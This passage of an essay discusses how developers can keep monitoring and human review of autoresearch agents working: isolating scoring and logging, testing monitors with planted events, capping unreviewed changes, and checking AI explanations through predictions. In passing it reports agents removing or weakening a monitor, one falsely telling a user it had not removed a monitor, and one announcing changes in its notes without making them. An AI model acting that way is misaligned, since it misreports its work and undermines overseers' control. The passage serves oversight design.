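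A list of forbidden parts can leave gaps when the parts overlap, as they often do in real software. A training program may include some of the code that measures its own performance, and a model's written reasoning may depend on the optimizer, the reward and the data. In one of the October cases that ABC News reported, the monitoring was built into a program that the agent had been told to move to a new system, so a rule that protected only the files labelled "monitor" would not have covered it.

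Herbert Simon's account of complex systems offers a partial answer. Limits work best where the connections between parts are few and weak, so developers can reduce and weaken those connections by moving scoring, logging and permissions into separate services that the research code can use but not edit. This is ordinary engineering, but it can be slow. When OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, it had to work through its research jobs one by one, and many were still on hold when it described the work in August.

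Where the overlap remains, a developer can test the monitor after every change instead of protecting a file. An automatic check could send a harmless test event that the monitor should report. If no report arrives, the system reverses the change, whichever file it was in. The check needs many different test events, because a monitor might still catch an obvious one after losing its ability to catch subtler problems.

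### When review is slower than output

Human review may be the hardest limit to sustain. Suppose an autoresearch agent runs 100 experiments in a night and keeps 15 changes, each of which takes half an hour to review carefully. Reviewing one night's work would take one person seven and a half hours. Sixteen agents would need 15 full-time reviewers, and a large company may run thousands of agents. Under that pressure, reviewers will probably start approving changes they have not understood.

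A company could look for signs of this in its own records. If it doubled its output of code with AI and the share of changes that someone later reversed did not rise, that would suggest that faster output need not lead to more obvious failures. But people usually reverse a change because they noticed a problem with it. A change that leaves a monitor with slightly less to read causes no crashes or customer complaints, so it would probably not show up in this measure. Ordinary software also has clearer requirements than a training method.

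Developers can reduce the amount of review instead of speeding it up. In the example, the agent could first retrain the model 15 times, leaving out a different kept change each time, which would take 75 minutes of computing. If only four changes mattered, the agent could discard the rest, retrain the model to confirm the result, and leave the reviewer with two hours of work. The final retraining is important because two changes that do the same job can each look unnecessary when removed alone. Proven kernels would bypass review, and the depth cap would rule out some architectures beforehand.

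If the review queue still grows, the developer has to slow the agents down or accept changes that nobody has reviewed. A fixed limit on unreviewed changes would require the developer to make that choice explicitly. For example, the search could stop automatically once 50 changes were waiting.

### Can AI explain what AI finds?

AI may also be able to explain the designs that automated search finds. Language models can now read strange radio-chip layouts well enough to help repair them, and they can write machine-checked proofs about kernels. They will probably get better at explaining designs as they get better at inventing them. Requiring human understanding could then slow research for the sake of reviewers with less expertise than the AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could even make itself more transparent if its evaluation rewarded transparency.

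This hope is reasonable where people can check the explanation without trusting the model that wrote it. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, and an experiment can show whether a prediction was right. Explanations that people cannot check are less reliable. In the ten-week architecture project described earlier, the agent announced changes of direction in its notes but did not make them. According to ABC News, one of OpenAI's agents falsely told a user that it had not removed a monitor.

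Developers can test an AI's explanation of a change before trusting it by checking the AI's predictions. Suppose a model that did not design the change has to predict whether each of ten alterations will raise or lower the score, and the answers are not obvious. Guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). A result that good would be evidence that the explanation captures how the component works under the tested conditions. To learn whether the change affects oversight, developers would also have to ask about that, such as whether a monitor will catch fewer planted violations after the change.
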